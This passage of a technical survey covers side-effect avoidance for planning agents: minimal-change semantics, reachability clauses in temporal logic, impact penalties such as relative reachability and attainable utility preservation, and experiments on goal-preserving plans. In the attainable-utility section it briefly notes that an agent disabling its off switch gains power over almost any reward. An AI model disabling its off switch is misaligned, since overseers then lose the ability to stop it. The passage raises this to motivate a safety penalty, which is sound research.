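The actions also supply information about causes. Herzig (2005) discusses a lamp in *On updates with integrity constraints* that is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Suppose both switches are up and somebody moves the first one down. Minimal change allows either the lamp to go out or the second switch to move by itself and keep the lamp on. A planner's action model specifies that moving one switch leaves the other alone. But a robot that can reach both switches may still move the second one to keep the lamp on, and minimal change allows that run too.

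Suppose the robot can also drive back into the kitchen. As with restoration clauses, the task formula has to be `F(Last ∧ delivered)`, so that the robot doesn't carry the cup back. Every successful run changes `delivered` and `cup_in_kitchen`. The table lists the other changes.

| Run | Steps | Other changes | Size of change set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the hall, then stay in the study | 4 | `at_kitchen`, `at_study`, `vase_intact` | 5 |
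| Across the hall and back | 6 | `vase_intact` | 3 |
| Through the passage, door left open | 9 | `at_kitchen`, `at_study`, `door_open` | 5 |
| Through the passage, door closed again | 10 | `at_kitchen`, `at_study` | 4 |
| Through the passage and back, door closed again | 16 | none | 2 |

The last run is minimal by both measures. It saves the vase and closes the door, although no one mentioned either. It also sends the robot back to the kitchen, only because the robot started there. That is useful if the robot's charger is in the kitchen, but not if someone wants to keep the robot nearby in the study.

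If the battery lasts for only ten steps, the last run is unavailable. Counting then selects the second run, in which the robot breaks the vase and returns, over the fourth, in which it spares the vase and stays in the study, because moving to another room changes two propositions and breaking the vase changes only one. Inclusion accepts both runs. Minimal change therefore gives the vase no special protection, and a designer who wants to protect it needs priorities like Winslett's.

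Unlike `dont-disturb`, minimal change never gives the robot a reason to refuse a task. If somebody blocks the back passage, the run across the hall and back becomes minimal, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

### Why no ordinary formula expresses it

Whether an LTL formula is true of a trace depends only on that trace. The ten-step run is minimal by inclusion if the battery lasts for only ten steps, but not if it lasts for sixteen. The trace is the same in both cases, so no LTL formula can be true of exactly the minimal runs in both. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that quantifies over several traces at once, can express the comparison between runs.

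For a known model, though, a planner can search for the answer and write it as an ordinary formula. Let $r_p$ be the restoration clause for $p$, and let $X$ be a possible exemption set. A run's change set lies within $X$ exactly if the run satisfies $r_p$ for every $p$ outside $X$. The planner can therefore test whether $X$ is large enough by looking for a run that satisfies

$$\varphi \wedge \bigwedge_{p \,\in\, P \setminus X} r_p$$

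With $n$ propositions there are $2^n$ exemption sets, or 128 for the robot. If the battery lasts sixteen steps, the smallest set that works is {`delivered`, `cup_in_kitchen`}, so the formula contains restoration clauses for the other five propositions. If there are several minimal sets, the formula needs one alternative for each, joined by "or". The formula is correct only for the model that the planner searched. If the passage is blocked later, no run satisfies the formula, and the planner must search again.

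Finding one minimal set is easier, because adding propositions to a set that works can never make it fail. After confirming that the task is possible, the planner can start with every proposition exempt and try withdrawing the exemptions one at a time, keeping each withdrawal that leaves the task possible. This takes $n$ tests. The order of withdrawal sets the priorities among propositions. If the robot has ten steps and the planner first withdraws the exemption for `vase_intact`, the vase is safe.

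### Minimizing disruption in planners

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) defines the disruption of a plan as the size of its change set. In its example, two plans for moving two packages by truck have the same cost. One leaves the truck where it began and changes four facts, while the other leaves it elsewhere and changes six. A designer could add the truck's starting place to the goal, but in larger problems nobody can tell in advance which facts the planner can preserve without making the task unsolvable. Klassen and colleagues had already defined plans that preserve as many propositions as possible, regardless of cost. Pozanco and colleagues minimize the cost of the actions plus a weight $\omega$ times the disruption.

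If each of the robot's steps carries a penalty of 1, the robot takes the short route and stays in the study when $\omega$ is below 1. When $\omega$ is between 1 and 10, it breaks the vase and drives back across the hall. It takes the sixteen-step run only when $\omega$ is above 10.

Pozanco and colleagues translate the problem for ordinary planners in two ways. The lazy translation checks every proposition after the plan reaches the goal and adds a penalty of $\omega$ for each one that differs from its initial value. This measures the disruption exactly, but only once the goal has been reached. The eager translation adds a penalty to each action for every effect that departs from the initial state. It doesn't remove the penalty when a later action reverses the effect, so it can overestimate the disruption.

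The eager charge is useless in the robot example. The robot incurs six charges on the short route, for `holding`, `at_kitchen`, `cup_in_kitchen`, `vase_intact`, `at_study` and `delivered`. It also incurs six on the long route, with `door_open` in place of `vase_intact`. Closing the door or returning to the kitchen does not reduce the total, so the short route is optimal at any weight.

An optimal planner solved 948 of 1,847 standard problems in their original form. With $\omega = 1$, it solved 893 in the eager translation but only 123 in the lazy one, which took from ten to 100,000 times as long as the original. The optimal plan for the original problem was usually no more disruptive than the plan for the translated problem. Depending on the weight, the lazy translation reduced disruption in 10% to 37% of the problems that the planner could solve both ways. In one satellite problem, it cut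 the number of changes from eight to three but raised the plan cost from 9 to 12. The benchmarks were not designed to encourage side effects, so the benefit could be larger on problems like the robot's.

Two related papers combine temporal logic with other kinds of change, but neither covers choosing among an agent's runs. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) is about altering a trace so that a predictive model gives a different output, and it uses temporal formulas to express background knowledge that the altered trace must respect. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) studies how to give up a belief when the beliefs are LTL formulas about a system.

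### "Or" read as "exactly one"

Suppose the hall also contains a lamp, and the designer knows only that crossing breaks the vase, the lamp or both, written as the effect `¬vase_intact ∨ ¬lamp_intact`. Breaking both is never a minimal change, so the possible models approach predicts that exactly one breaks. A planner could then rely on the other surviving, although nothing the designer wrote supports this. Counting changes has the same problem. In Herzig's example, Sherlock Holmes supposes that the butler or the gardener was the murderer, and minimal change rules out that both did it.

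The fifth postulate leads to this reading. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both false, and updating by $p \vee q$ could make both true. Since $p$ holds in that outcome, the postulate implies that updating by $(p \vee q) \wedge p$ could also produce it. This formula is equivalent to $p$, so by the fourth postulate, updating by $p$ could produce the same outcome. But updating by $p$ alone should leave $q$ false. A method that satisfies both postulates and keeps $q$ false when updating by $p$ therefore cannot make both true when updating by $p \vee q$.

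Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operators from the literature and judged only two satisfactory. The majority of the operators violated most of the postulates, but Herzig and Rifi argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable. Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2014) report in *Compositional Belief Update* that Herzig and Rifi rejected the second, fifth and sixth postulates, considered the seventh unimportant, and kept the first, third, fourth and eighth. Herzig and Rifi also argued that an update should not treat "or" as exclusive. *A knowledge-based framework for belief change, part II* (1994) concluded that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

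The objection to the fifth postulate is serious because that postulate expresses the minimality of change. Winslett's standard semantics is one alternative that gives up minimality. It lets every proposition that occurs in the new information change and keeps all the others fixed. Under this semantics, the vase, the lamp or both may be broken after the robot crosses the hall. Updating $p \wedge (q \leftrightarrow r)$ by $q \vee r$ again gives $p \wedge (q \vee r)$. The rule is essentially that of the frame conjunction, applied to a single change, so idle mentions cause the same problem unless a test for semantic dependence excludes them.

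Delgrande and colleagues instead build the update from the structure of the new formula. The result for $a \vee b$ is a function of the results for $a$ and for $b$, and conjunction has its own rule. Standard semantics is the simplest interesting case of their method. Equivalent formulas can give different updates unless the designer restricts how they are written. But if the beliefs are a disjunction of conjunctions and the new formula has bounded size, the update takes only linear time in the size of the beliefs.

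The exclusive reading is less of a problem for choosing runs. If a robot is asked to bring the cup or a book, delivering only one of them is normally fine. But if both are on one tray, minimal change forbids bringing the whole tray, even if this is easier and nobody would mind.

### Changing the system model

Zhang and Ding apply minimal change to the system itself. They start with a model $(S, R, L)$ that violates a CTL formula and look for the smallest modification that makes the formula true. There are five primitive operations:

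- add a transition
- remove a transition
- change the label of a state
- add a state
- remove an isolated state

One modified model is at least as close to the original as another if, for each operation, its set of changes is contained in the other's. If both modify the labels of the same states, the first must also change only propositions that the other changes in each of those states. A model that satisfies the formula is admissible if no other such model is strictly closer. Zhang and Ding prove that this form of update satisfies all eight postulates. Deciding whether a given model is admissible is co-NP-complete, even for formulas such as $\mathsf{EX}\psi$ where $\psi$ has no temporal operators.

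Their first example is a microwave oven that can start and then never heat the food. One minimal repair removes the transition that allows this, and another relabels two states so that the oven has not started in them.

The method could make the robot's world satisfy `AG vase_intact` by removing the transitions on which the vase breaks, or by relabeling the states that follow them so that the vase is whole. The first repair corresponds to blocking the hall, and the second to fastening the vase to its stand. Both change the system, whereas minimal change over runs leaves the system alone and selects what the robot does in it. If a designer changes the labels without fastening the vase, the robot will plan as if the vase were unbreakable.

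The second example, a protocol for the Andrew File System, has 26 reachable states, six of which violate the desired property. The designer can repair each of these states by cutting the path to it or by relabelling it, which gives $2^6 = 64$ admissible models. Cutting all six paths produces one of these models, but it also makes unreachable several states that never violated the property.

Zhang and Ding therefore added a second requirement, that as many of the original reachable states as possible stay reachable in the repaired model with their labels unchanged. "As many as possible" again refers to inclusion. The requirement rules out the model with all six paths cut and reduces the candidates from 64 to 36. Deciding whether a given model meets both requirements is still co-NP-complete.

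## Clauses that keep states and goals reachable

Zhang and Ding's last requirement keeps states of a repaired system reachable. A reachability clause puts a similar constraint on an agent. The robot may change a proposition as long as the change can still be undone, even if nobody ever undoes it.

In CTL the clause for a proposition $p$ is `AG EF p`. Read literally, it covers every state that any run could reach, and in the robot's world `AG EF vase_intact` is then false before the robot has moved, because the robot could cross the hall. A constraint on the agent should cover only the states that the agent visits. A run $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ therefore satisfies the clause if

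$$s_i \models \mathsf{EF}\,p \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } n$$

$p$ stays reachable if, from each visited state, some sequence of possible actions leads to a state where $p$ is true. The sequence may continue after the task ends, and an LTL formula evaluated on the task's finite trace cannot account for those later actions.

Suppose again that the robot can drive back from the study. The table compares the clause with inertia and restoration, where $p$ is `¬door_open` for the door and `vase_intact` for the vase.

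| Constraint | Opens the door and leaves it open | Opens the door and closes it again | Breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | violated | violated | violated |
| Restoration | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Reachability | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Of the three, only the reachability clause allows the nine-step route with the door left open. All three forbid breaking the vase, because no action repairs it.

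The clause also needs no exemption set for this errand. Let $\iota$ describe the robot's whole initial label: the robot and the cup are in the kitchen, the vase is whole, and the other propositions are false. The long route satisfies `AG EF ι`, since the robot could carry the cup back, close the door on the way and put the cup on the counter. By contrast, a frame conjunction for the same seven propositions makes the errand impossible. A designer can also replace $p$ with a goal, as Klassen and colleagues do when they look for plans that leave other agents able to reach their goals.

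### Why no linear formula expresses the clause

Suppose two worlds each contain only a door, which is open at the start. In the first, the door can stay open or somebody can close it, and a closed door stays closed. In the second, the door is jammed open. O stands for the label {`door_open`} and C for the empty label.

| World | Traces | `AG EF ¬door_open` |
|---|---|---|
| Working door | OOO… forever, and any number of O's (at least one) followed by C's forever | true |
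| Jammed door | OOO… forever | false |

A system satisfies a linear formula if all its traces do. Srivathsan (2015), in *Unit-7* of a model checking course, writes this as $\mathit{Traces}(TS) \subseteq P$, where $P$ is the set of traces with the required property. The jammed door's only trace is also a trace of the working door, so the jammed door satisfies every linear formula that the working door satisfies.

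Suppose some LTL formula $\varphi$ were equivalent to `AG EF ¬door_open`. It would be true of the working door, and therefore also of the jammed door, where `AG EF ¬door_open` is false. So there is no such formula. The proof does not depend on which operators LTL has, so it covers every language whose formulas describe single traces, whether finite or infinite. *Model checking* (2019) calls the result well known and credits a textbook by Baier and Katoen.

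Removing behaviours from a system never makes a true linear formula false, but it can remove a possibility.

### What goes wrong when the policy is fixed

A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, so choosing one removes behaviours. In a deterministic world, only one run remains. Each state on it has exactly one successor, so "some path" and "every path" mean the same thing, and `AG EF p` reduces to `G F p`. If a robot parks after its errand and waits, `G F ¬door_open` requires the door to be closed at the end, which is the same requirement as the restoration clause. The reachability clause therefore requires the robot to close the door, even if the designer chose it so that the robot could leave the door open.

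This happens whenever a tool evaluates the formula on the system that the policy produces. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL* Constraints* (2017) defines satisfaction this way. It starts with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, in which no choices remain, and the formula has to hold in that chain.

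What counts as possible should depend on the actions available in the world. Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, use a logic called π-CTL* that keeps the two ideas apart. Its quantifiers $\mathsf{A}$ and $\mathsf{E}$ range over all paths in the world, while $\mathsf{A}_\pi$ and $\mathsf{E}_\pi$ range only over paths that follow the policy $\pi$. In this notation, the intended clause is

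$$\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,(\mathsf{E}\mathsf{F}\,p)$$

and the mistaken reading is $\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,(\mathsf{E}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,p)$. Every path of the policy is also a path in the world, so the mistaken reading implies the intended one. The mistake can therefore make a specification too strict, but never too lax.

For the task itself, the policy-bound formula is often the right one. Suppose the gripper sometimes misses the cup. Strong planning requires guaranteed delivery, $\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,delivered$, which no policy can achieve because the gripper might miss every time. Weak planning requires only $\mathsf{E}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,delivered$, which is true even of a robot that tries once and then gives up. The formula $\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,(\mathsf{E}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,delivered)$ defines strong cyclic planning, which *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) describes as a viable compromise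 between the two. This formula requires the robot to keep trying while the cup is on the counter. If the world has finitely many states and each attempt has the same positive chance of success, the robot delivers the cup with probability 1.

The robot's full specification is then

$$\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,\big(\mathsf{E}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,delivered \;\wedge\; \mathsf{E}\mathsf{F}\,\neg door\_open \;\wedge\; \mathsf{E}\mathsf{F}\,vase\_intact\big)$$

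The robot's own policy has to keep delivery possible, but the world's actions are enough for the door and the vase.

Control engineers call a requirement of the same form non-blockingness. In supervisory control, a supervisor watches a machine and disables some of its possible next events. The designer marks certain states as completed work, and the supervised machine must always be able to reach a marked state. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) give the example of a factory that should finish each product and then return all its components to their initial states. They also describe a coffee machine that grinds and brews in one state and returns to its marked starting state when it delivers the cup, so a supervisor that never enabled delivery would be blocking.

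Engineers evaluate non-blockingness with the supervisor in place, but it does not become a guarantee the way the robot's clause did, because the supervisor can leave several events enabled and the machine may execute any of them. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) distinguishes non-blockingness from the stronger property of liveness, which guarantees that the system will repeatedly return to a marked state. Reachability differs from restoration in the same way.

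### Labelling the states from which p is reachable

The usual workaround is to compute in advance where `EF p` is true and add the answer to the labels. Let $W_0$ be the set of states where $p$ holds. At each round, add the states from which some action can lead into the set so far:

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{s : \text{some action can lead from } s \text{ into } W_k\}$$

When a round adds nothing, the set contains exactly the states where `EF p` is true. The designer then defines a new proposition, say `can_p`, that is true in those states, and adds `G can_p` to the task formula. This is an ordinary LTL formula that any of the planners described earlier can handle.

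For the vase, no action leads from a broken vase to a whole one, so the computation stops at $W_0$ and the new proposition is the same as `vase_intact`. For the door, $W_0$ contains the states with the door closed. The next round adds the states in which the robot stands beside the open door, and each later round adds those one step further away, until the set contains every state.

The clause rules out the nine-step route if the robot's battery lasts for ten steps, the charge is part of the state, and nobody else can close the door. On that route, the robot enters the study at step 8 with two steps of charge left, but it would need four to go back and close the door, so `can_close` becomes false. The robot has to close the door as it passes, which gives the ten-step route.

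The new label is consistent with the proof about the two doors because `can_close` is true at every step in the working door's world and false at every step in the jammed door's. The jammed door's trace is therefore no longer a trace of the working door.

With an explicit list of states, the computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but the number of states can double with every proposition. A planner can instead check only the states it visits, but each check is then a separate planning problem. The label's accuracy also depends on the model's. A camera can check whether the vase is whole, but whether anyone could repair it depends on which repairs the model includes. If the model includes a repair with glue that doesn't work in practice, it will allow the robot to break the vase.

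Synthesis tools use a similar device. *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (2017) states that LTL "leaves the designer without *structural* properties" and translates CTL\* specifications into LTL so that existing LTL synthesizers can handle them. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) illustrates the translation with subformulas such as `EF g`. The system has to output a number that stands for a sequence of inputs, and the LTL formula requires that $g$ become true if the environment supplies those inputs. The translated specification is realizable exactly when the original is, and the worst-case complexity stays the same, though the smallest satisfying system may be larger. But these formulas only cover what could happen under different environment inputs while the system follows its strategy. To express what the robot could have done instead, the designer still needs a label computed from the world's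 actions.

### Restoring by luck, with high probability, or without the robot's help

Suppose the robot has glue that repairs a broken vase one time in ten and otherwise ruins it permanently. `EF vase_intact` is still true after the vase breaks, because at least one path leads to an intact vase. A designer who wants restoration to be certain needs to specify that some policy guarantees it.

Baral and Zhao prove that π-CTL* has no way of saying this. In their example, an agent wants to reach a state where $p$ is true, using an action that may or may not get it there. In one world it has nothing better. In the other, it could also choose an action that is certain to work. An agent that uses the unreliable action in both worlds is doing its best only in the first, yet it satisfies exactly the same π-CTL* formulas in both. They add the quantifier $\mathsf{EP}$, "there is a policy", which gives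 the clause

$$\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,(\mathsf{EP}\,\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{F}\,p)$$

The inner $\mathsf{A}_\pi$ refers to the policy that $\mathsf{EP}$ introduces. With this clause, the robot may not rely on the glue.

**Probability thresholds.** A designer can require that $p$ be reachable with a probability of at least, say, 0.9, which is stronger than requiring that $p$ be possible and weaker than requiring that it be certain. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) writes this condition as $\mathsf{P}_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{F}\,p]$, but papers differ on what it means for an agent that can choose its actions. The tableau method evaluates it under the fixed policy. In *Probabilistic Plan Synthesis for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), a state satisfies it if some control policy reaches $p$ with at least that probability. A reachability clause needs this second reading.

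According to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), finding a policy that satisfies an arbitrary PCTL formula is NP-complete when the policy can use neither memory nor randomness, and some formulas need both. With both allowed, the problem is undecidable for logics slightly richer than PCTL, and may be undecidable for PCTL itself. The reachability clause avoids most of this difficulty because the highest probability of reaching $p$ from a state, over all policies, doesn't depend on which policy the robot has chosen. A program can compute this probability for every state in time polynomial in the size of the model, label the states where it is at least 0.9, and require every state the robot visits to have that label.

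**Other agents' abilities.** `EF p` does not specify who brings $p$ about. If the robot locks the back door and keeps the key, `EF ¬door_locked` is still true because the robot could unlock the door, but a resident without a key cannot get out. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has the formula $\langle\langle C \rangle\rangle \mathsf{F}\,p$, which means that the agents in the group $C$ have a strategy that brings about $p$ whatever everyone else does. The clause

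$$\mathsf{A}_\pi\mathsf{G}\,\langle\langle resident \rangle\rangle \mathsf{F}\,\neg door\_locked$$

forbids the robot to lock the resident in. It may be too strict in other cases, since it counts everything the robot could do to interfere, including things its policy would never do.

### Penalties for lost options

A clause is either true or false, so breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Between 2018 and 2020, reinforcement learning researchers developed graded versions that change the agent's reward according to how much it can still do. The algorithms are now mainly of historical interest because researchers tested them on small grids, but later work still builds on their definitions.

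**Relative reachability.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the highest probability of ever reaching $y$. The maximum covers all policies, so the definition avoids the fixed-policy trap.

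A simple penalty is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ a baseline, such as the initial state. This is `AG EF` of the baseline state turned into a number. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty.

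The two penalties differ on the box gridworld of Leike and colleagues. Moving the box makes the exact starting state unreachable, because even if the agent pushes the box back, it ends up on the other side of it. The simple penalty is therefore at its maximum on both paths, so the agent took the shorter one and wedged the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because more states become unreachable, so the agent took the longer path. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe behaviour and 1 is the best possible, the simple penalty scored 0 and relative reachability close to 1.

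Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but not by much. Suppose that vases break independently, nobody can repair them, everything else is reversible, and $\gamma_r = 1$. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, breaking a second removes half of the remainder, and after $k$ vases the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The tenth vase adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would help, but somebody or something has to supply the weights. The exact method also compares every pair of states, so it is not practical beyond small grids.

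**Attainable utility preservation.** Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward of type $R_i$ that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

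The method subtracts $\lambda\,\delta(s,a)/Z(s)$ from the task reward for each action. The divisor $Z(s)$, usually $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, keeps the penalty roughly independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards, and a larger weight $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. Unlike relative reachability, the penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to earn almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

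The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were random and unrelated to crates, people or vases, but the agent still passed all five test gridworlds. Relative reachability passed three. In a version that learned without a model of its world, as few as five random rewards prevented side effects. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five gridworlds if it used their baseline and also counted gains, so the result mostly supports those two choices.

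**Future tasks.** Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive the reward from an explanation of why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach state $g_i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get there from $s$, the extra reward is

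$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

$D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. If the only possible future task is to return to the initial state, this becomes a reward for reversibility. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode in four gridworlds. In the last two, the agent has to collect coins, which disappear, without getting boxes stuck.

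| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network estimate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility helped only where the agent could complete the task reversibly. Elsewhere the agent lost that reward whatever it did, so it behaved as if the reward did not exist. In deterministic worlds, a version that compares the agent with a baseline policy creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

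*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) extends the idea by treating side effects as extra work for the robot in its later tasks. In one example, a robot has to move block A to the red region, and later block B to the blue one. A short-sighted planner puts another block, F, in the blue region during the first task and has to move it again for the second. The anticipatory planner puts F in the white region from the start, which takes slightly more effort. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the $Q$ values with arbitrary scores. It also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during use to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

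*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that future tasks and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options rather than other people's, and do so only through an extra reward. If a door is locked and the robot has the key, the robot has lost nothing, so neither penalty would reflect that the resident can't leave. The paper instead proposes a method that first constrains harm to the other party, then uses the agent's objective to choose among the remaining behaviours.

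### Restorable, but never restored

A robot can satisfy every reachability clause without restoring anything, as long as somebody could restore everything later. It can leave every door open, empty every drawer onto the floor and leave the cup in the bath. Reachability clauses prevent permanent loss but not mess, so most people would also want a restoration clause for the door.

The clause also puts no limit on effort, so a door that takes an hour to reach counts the same as one beside the robot. Discounting helps by lowering the reachability of distant states. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state a hundred steps away has a reachability of about 0.37.

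Separate reachability clauses can each be true even when their goals can't be achieved together. Suppose the robot breaks two vases and has enough reliable glue to repair only one. Either vase can still be made whole, so `EF vase_1` and `EF vase_2` are both true, but no path leads to a state where both are whole. A designer who wants both vases to stay recoverable together has to write `AG EF (vase_1 ∧ vase_2)`. To cover the whole vocabulary, the clause has to include the complete initial label, as in `AG EF ι`.

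Requiring the exact initial state to stay reachable goes too far. If the state includes a clock, the clause is false after one step, even if the robot stands still, because no action turns back time. The clause also becomes false once the robot uses up anything it cannot replace. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. As a strict constraint, the clause forbids the omelette. If the state includes a clock, a strict constraint rules out every run, and a penalty is the same for every run, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one to another. Turner and colleagues similarly note that measuring change from the starting state can penalize an agent for the moving hands of a clock.

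`AG EF ι` avoids the problem because none of the robot's seven propositions describes the time or the battery. None describes the floor either, so the long route satisfies the clause even though it scratches the floor permanently. If the designer adds a proposition for scratches, the long route violates the clause too, and the robot has to leave the cup in the kitchen.

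## Experiments that compare unchanged propositions with preserved goals

A plan that changes few propositions can still change one that another agent needs. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues tested this by solving the same planning problems under different objectives. One objective keeps as many propositions as possible unchanged, and two others preserve other agents' ability to achieve their goals.

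### What a plan can break

Their setting has two phases. The acting agent carries out its whole plan, and then some agent, possibly the same one, pursues a goal of its own. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates who cook one after another in a shared kitchen. They define side effects on propositions, on goals and on policies:

- A fluent side effect is a side effect in the sense used so far, an unrequested change to a proposition.
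- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could reach some goal before the plan but has no way of reaching it afterwards.
- A policy side effect occurs when a particular policy would have reached the goal before the plan but no longer does, even if the agent could get there some other way.

A fluent-preserving plan has the fewest fluent side effects of all plans that achieve the task. For goals, somebody first has to supply a set $H$ of pairs $(g,i)$, each a goal and an agent who may want it, with a weight $w(g,i)$ for each pair. If the plan ends in state $s_n$, its score is

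$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot[\,i \text{ cannot reach } g \text{ from } s_n\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest score. A policy-preserving plan minimizes the same kind of sum over pairs of a goal and a policy. If each weight is the probability that this agent will pursue this goal next, a goal-preserving plan minimizes the chance of having blocked whoever comes next. The weights can also express how much it matters that people keep an option they will probably never use.

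If a plan makes a goal unreachable, every policy that used to reach it fails, but a policy can also fail while the goal remains reachable. Suppose a resident always looks for the cup in the kitchen. After the robot delivers the cup to the study, that policy fails, although the resident could still walk to the study and get it.

When the robot with a ten-step battery minimizes the number of changes, it breaks the vase and drives back to the kitchen. If it preserves goals instead, and $H$ contains a resident who may want to put flowers in the vase, that run scores 1 and the run through the back passage scores 0, so the robot spares the vase. It may still leave the passage door open, and the vase is protected only if someone lists a goal that needs it.

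### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues translate each objective into a planning problem with action costs, so that existing planners can solve it. For fluent preservation, the translation makes these additions:

1. An action called `end` becomes possible when the task's goal is true. Once the planner takes it, the agent's original actions are no longer possible.
2. Each proposition outside the goal gets a free "unchanged" action, possible only after `end` and only if the proposition has its initial value.
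3. Each of these propositions also gets a "changed" action that costs 1, possible only after `end` and only if the value differs from the initial one.
4. The new goal requires the planner to have taken one of the two actions for every such proposition.

The added actions are bookkeeping, and the robot carries out only the part of the plan before `end`. A plan's cost is therefore the number of propositions in its change set, not counting the goal's own, which is 4 for the short route and 3 for the long route with the door closed again. The original actions have zero cost, so the planner will add any number of steps to avoid one change. Klassen and colleagues fix the order of the bookkeeping actions in advance so that the planner doesn't try every possible order.

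For policy preservation, the input includes a policy, which is a plan that another agent might follow. The translation works backwards from that agent's goal to compute which facts must hold for the last action to succeed, for the last two, and so on. After `end`, the planner can mark the policy as preserved without penalty if any of these sets of facts holds, since the other agent can then start its plan from the corresponding action. Otherwise, the planner incurs a penalty equal to the policy's weight.

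Goal preservation is harder because checking whether an agent can still reach a goal is itself a planning problem. The translation makes the planner solve this problem as part of the same plan. When the acting agent has achieved its task, an action called `clone` copies the value of every proposition. A `reset` action then hands control to one of the agents in $H$, and the planner looks for actions that take this agent to its goal. If it finds some, it marks the goal as reached without penalty. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight. Before the next goal, another `reset` restores every proposition from the copies, so each agent starts from the state that the acting agent left behind.

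In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove all three translations correct. They show that any plan for the original problem can be converted into one for the translated problem whose cost is no higher than the original plan's side-effect score, and that the reverse conversion also works. The lowest-cost translated plan therefore begins with a plan that has the fewest side effects.

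### What the plans broke

The test problems come from a wildlife domain the researchers invented and from adapted versions of three standard domains, in which aircraft carry passengers (zeno), robots paint floor tiles (floortile) and hoists store crates (storage). In the wildlife domain, a truck leaking oil drives across a grid to a factory. Animals cannot enter a cell with oil on it, but the truck can clean up to three cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain.

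In the table, "ordinary" means planning without regard to side effects. All weights are 1.

| Problem | Changed propositions: ordinary / fluent-preserving | Defeated policies: ordinary / fluent-preserving / policy-preserving | Blocked goals: ordinary / fluent-preserving / goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 1 (of 3) | 3 / 3 / 1 (of 3) |
| zeno-a | 7 / 5 | 4 / 4 / 3 (of 5) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 2) |
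| zeno-b | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 / 0 (of 4) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 2) |
| zeno-c | 5 / 3 | 3 / 3 / 3 (of 7) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 4) |
| floortile-a | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 / 0 (of 4) | 0 / 1 / 0 (of 2) |
| floortile-b | 5 / 1 | 4 / 3 / 0 (of 4) | 0 / 0 / 0 (of 2) |
| floortile-c | 5 / 1 | 8 / 5 / 1 (of 8) | 1 / 0 / 0 (of 4) |
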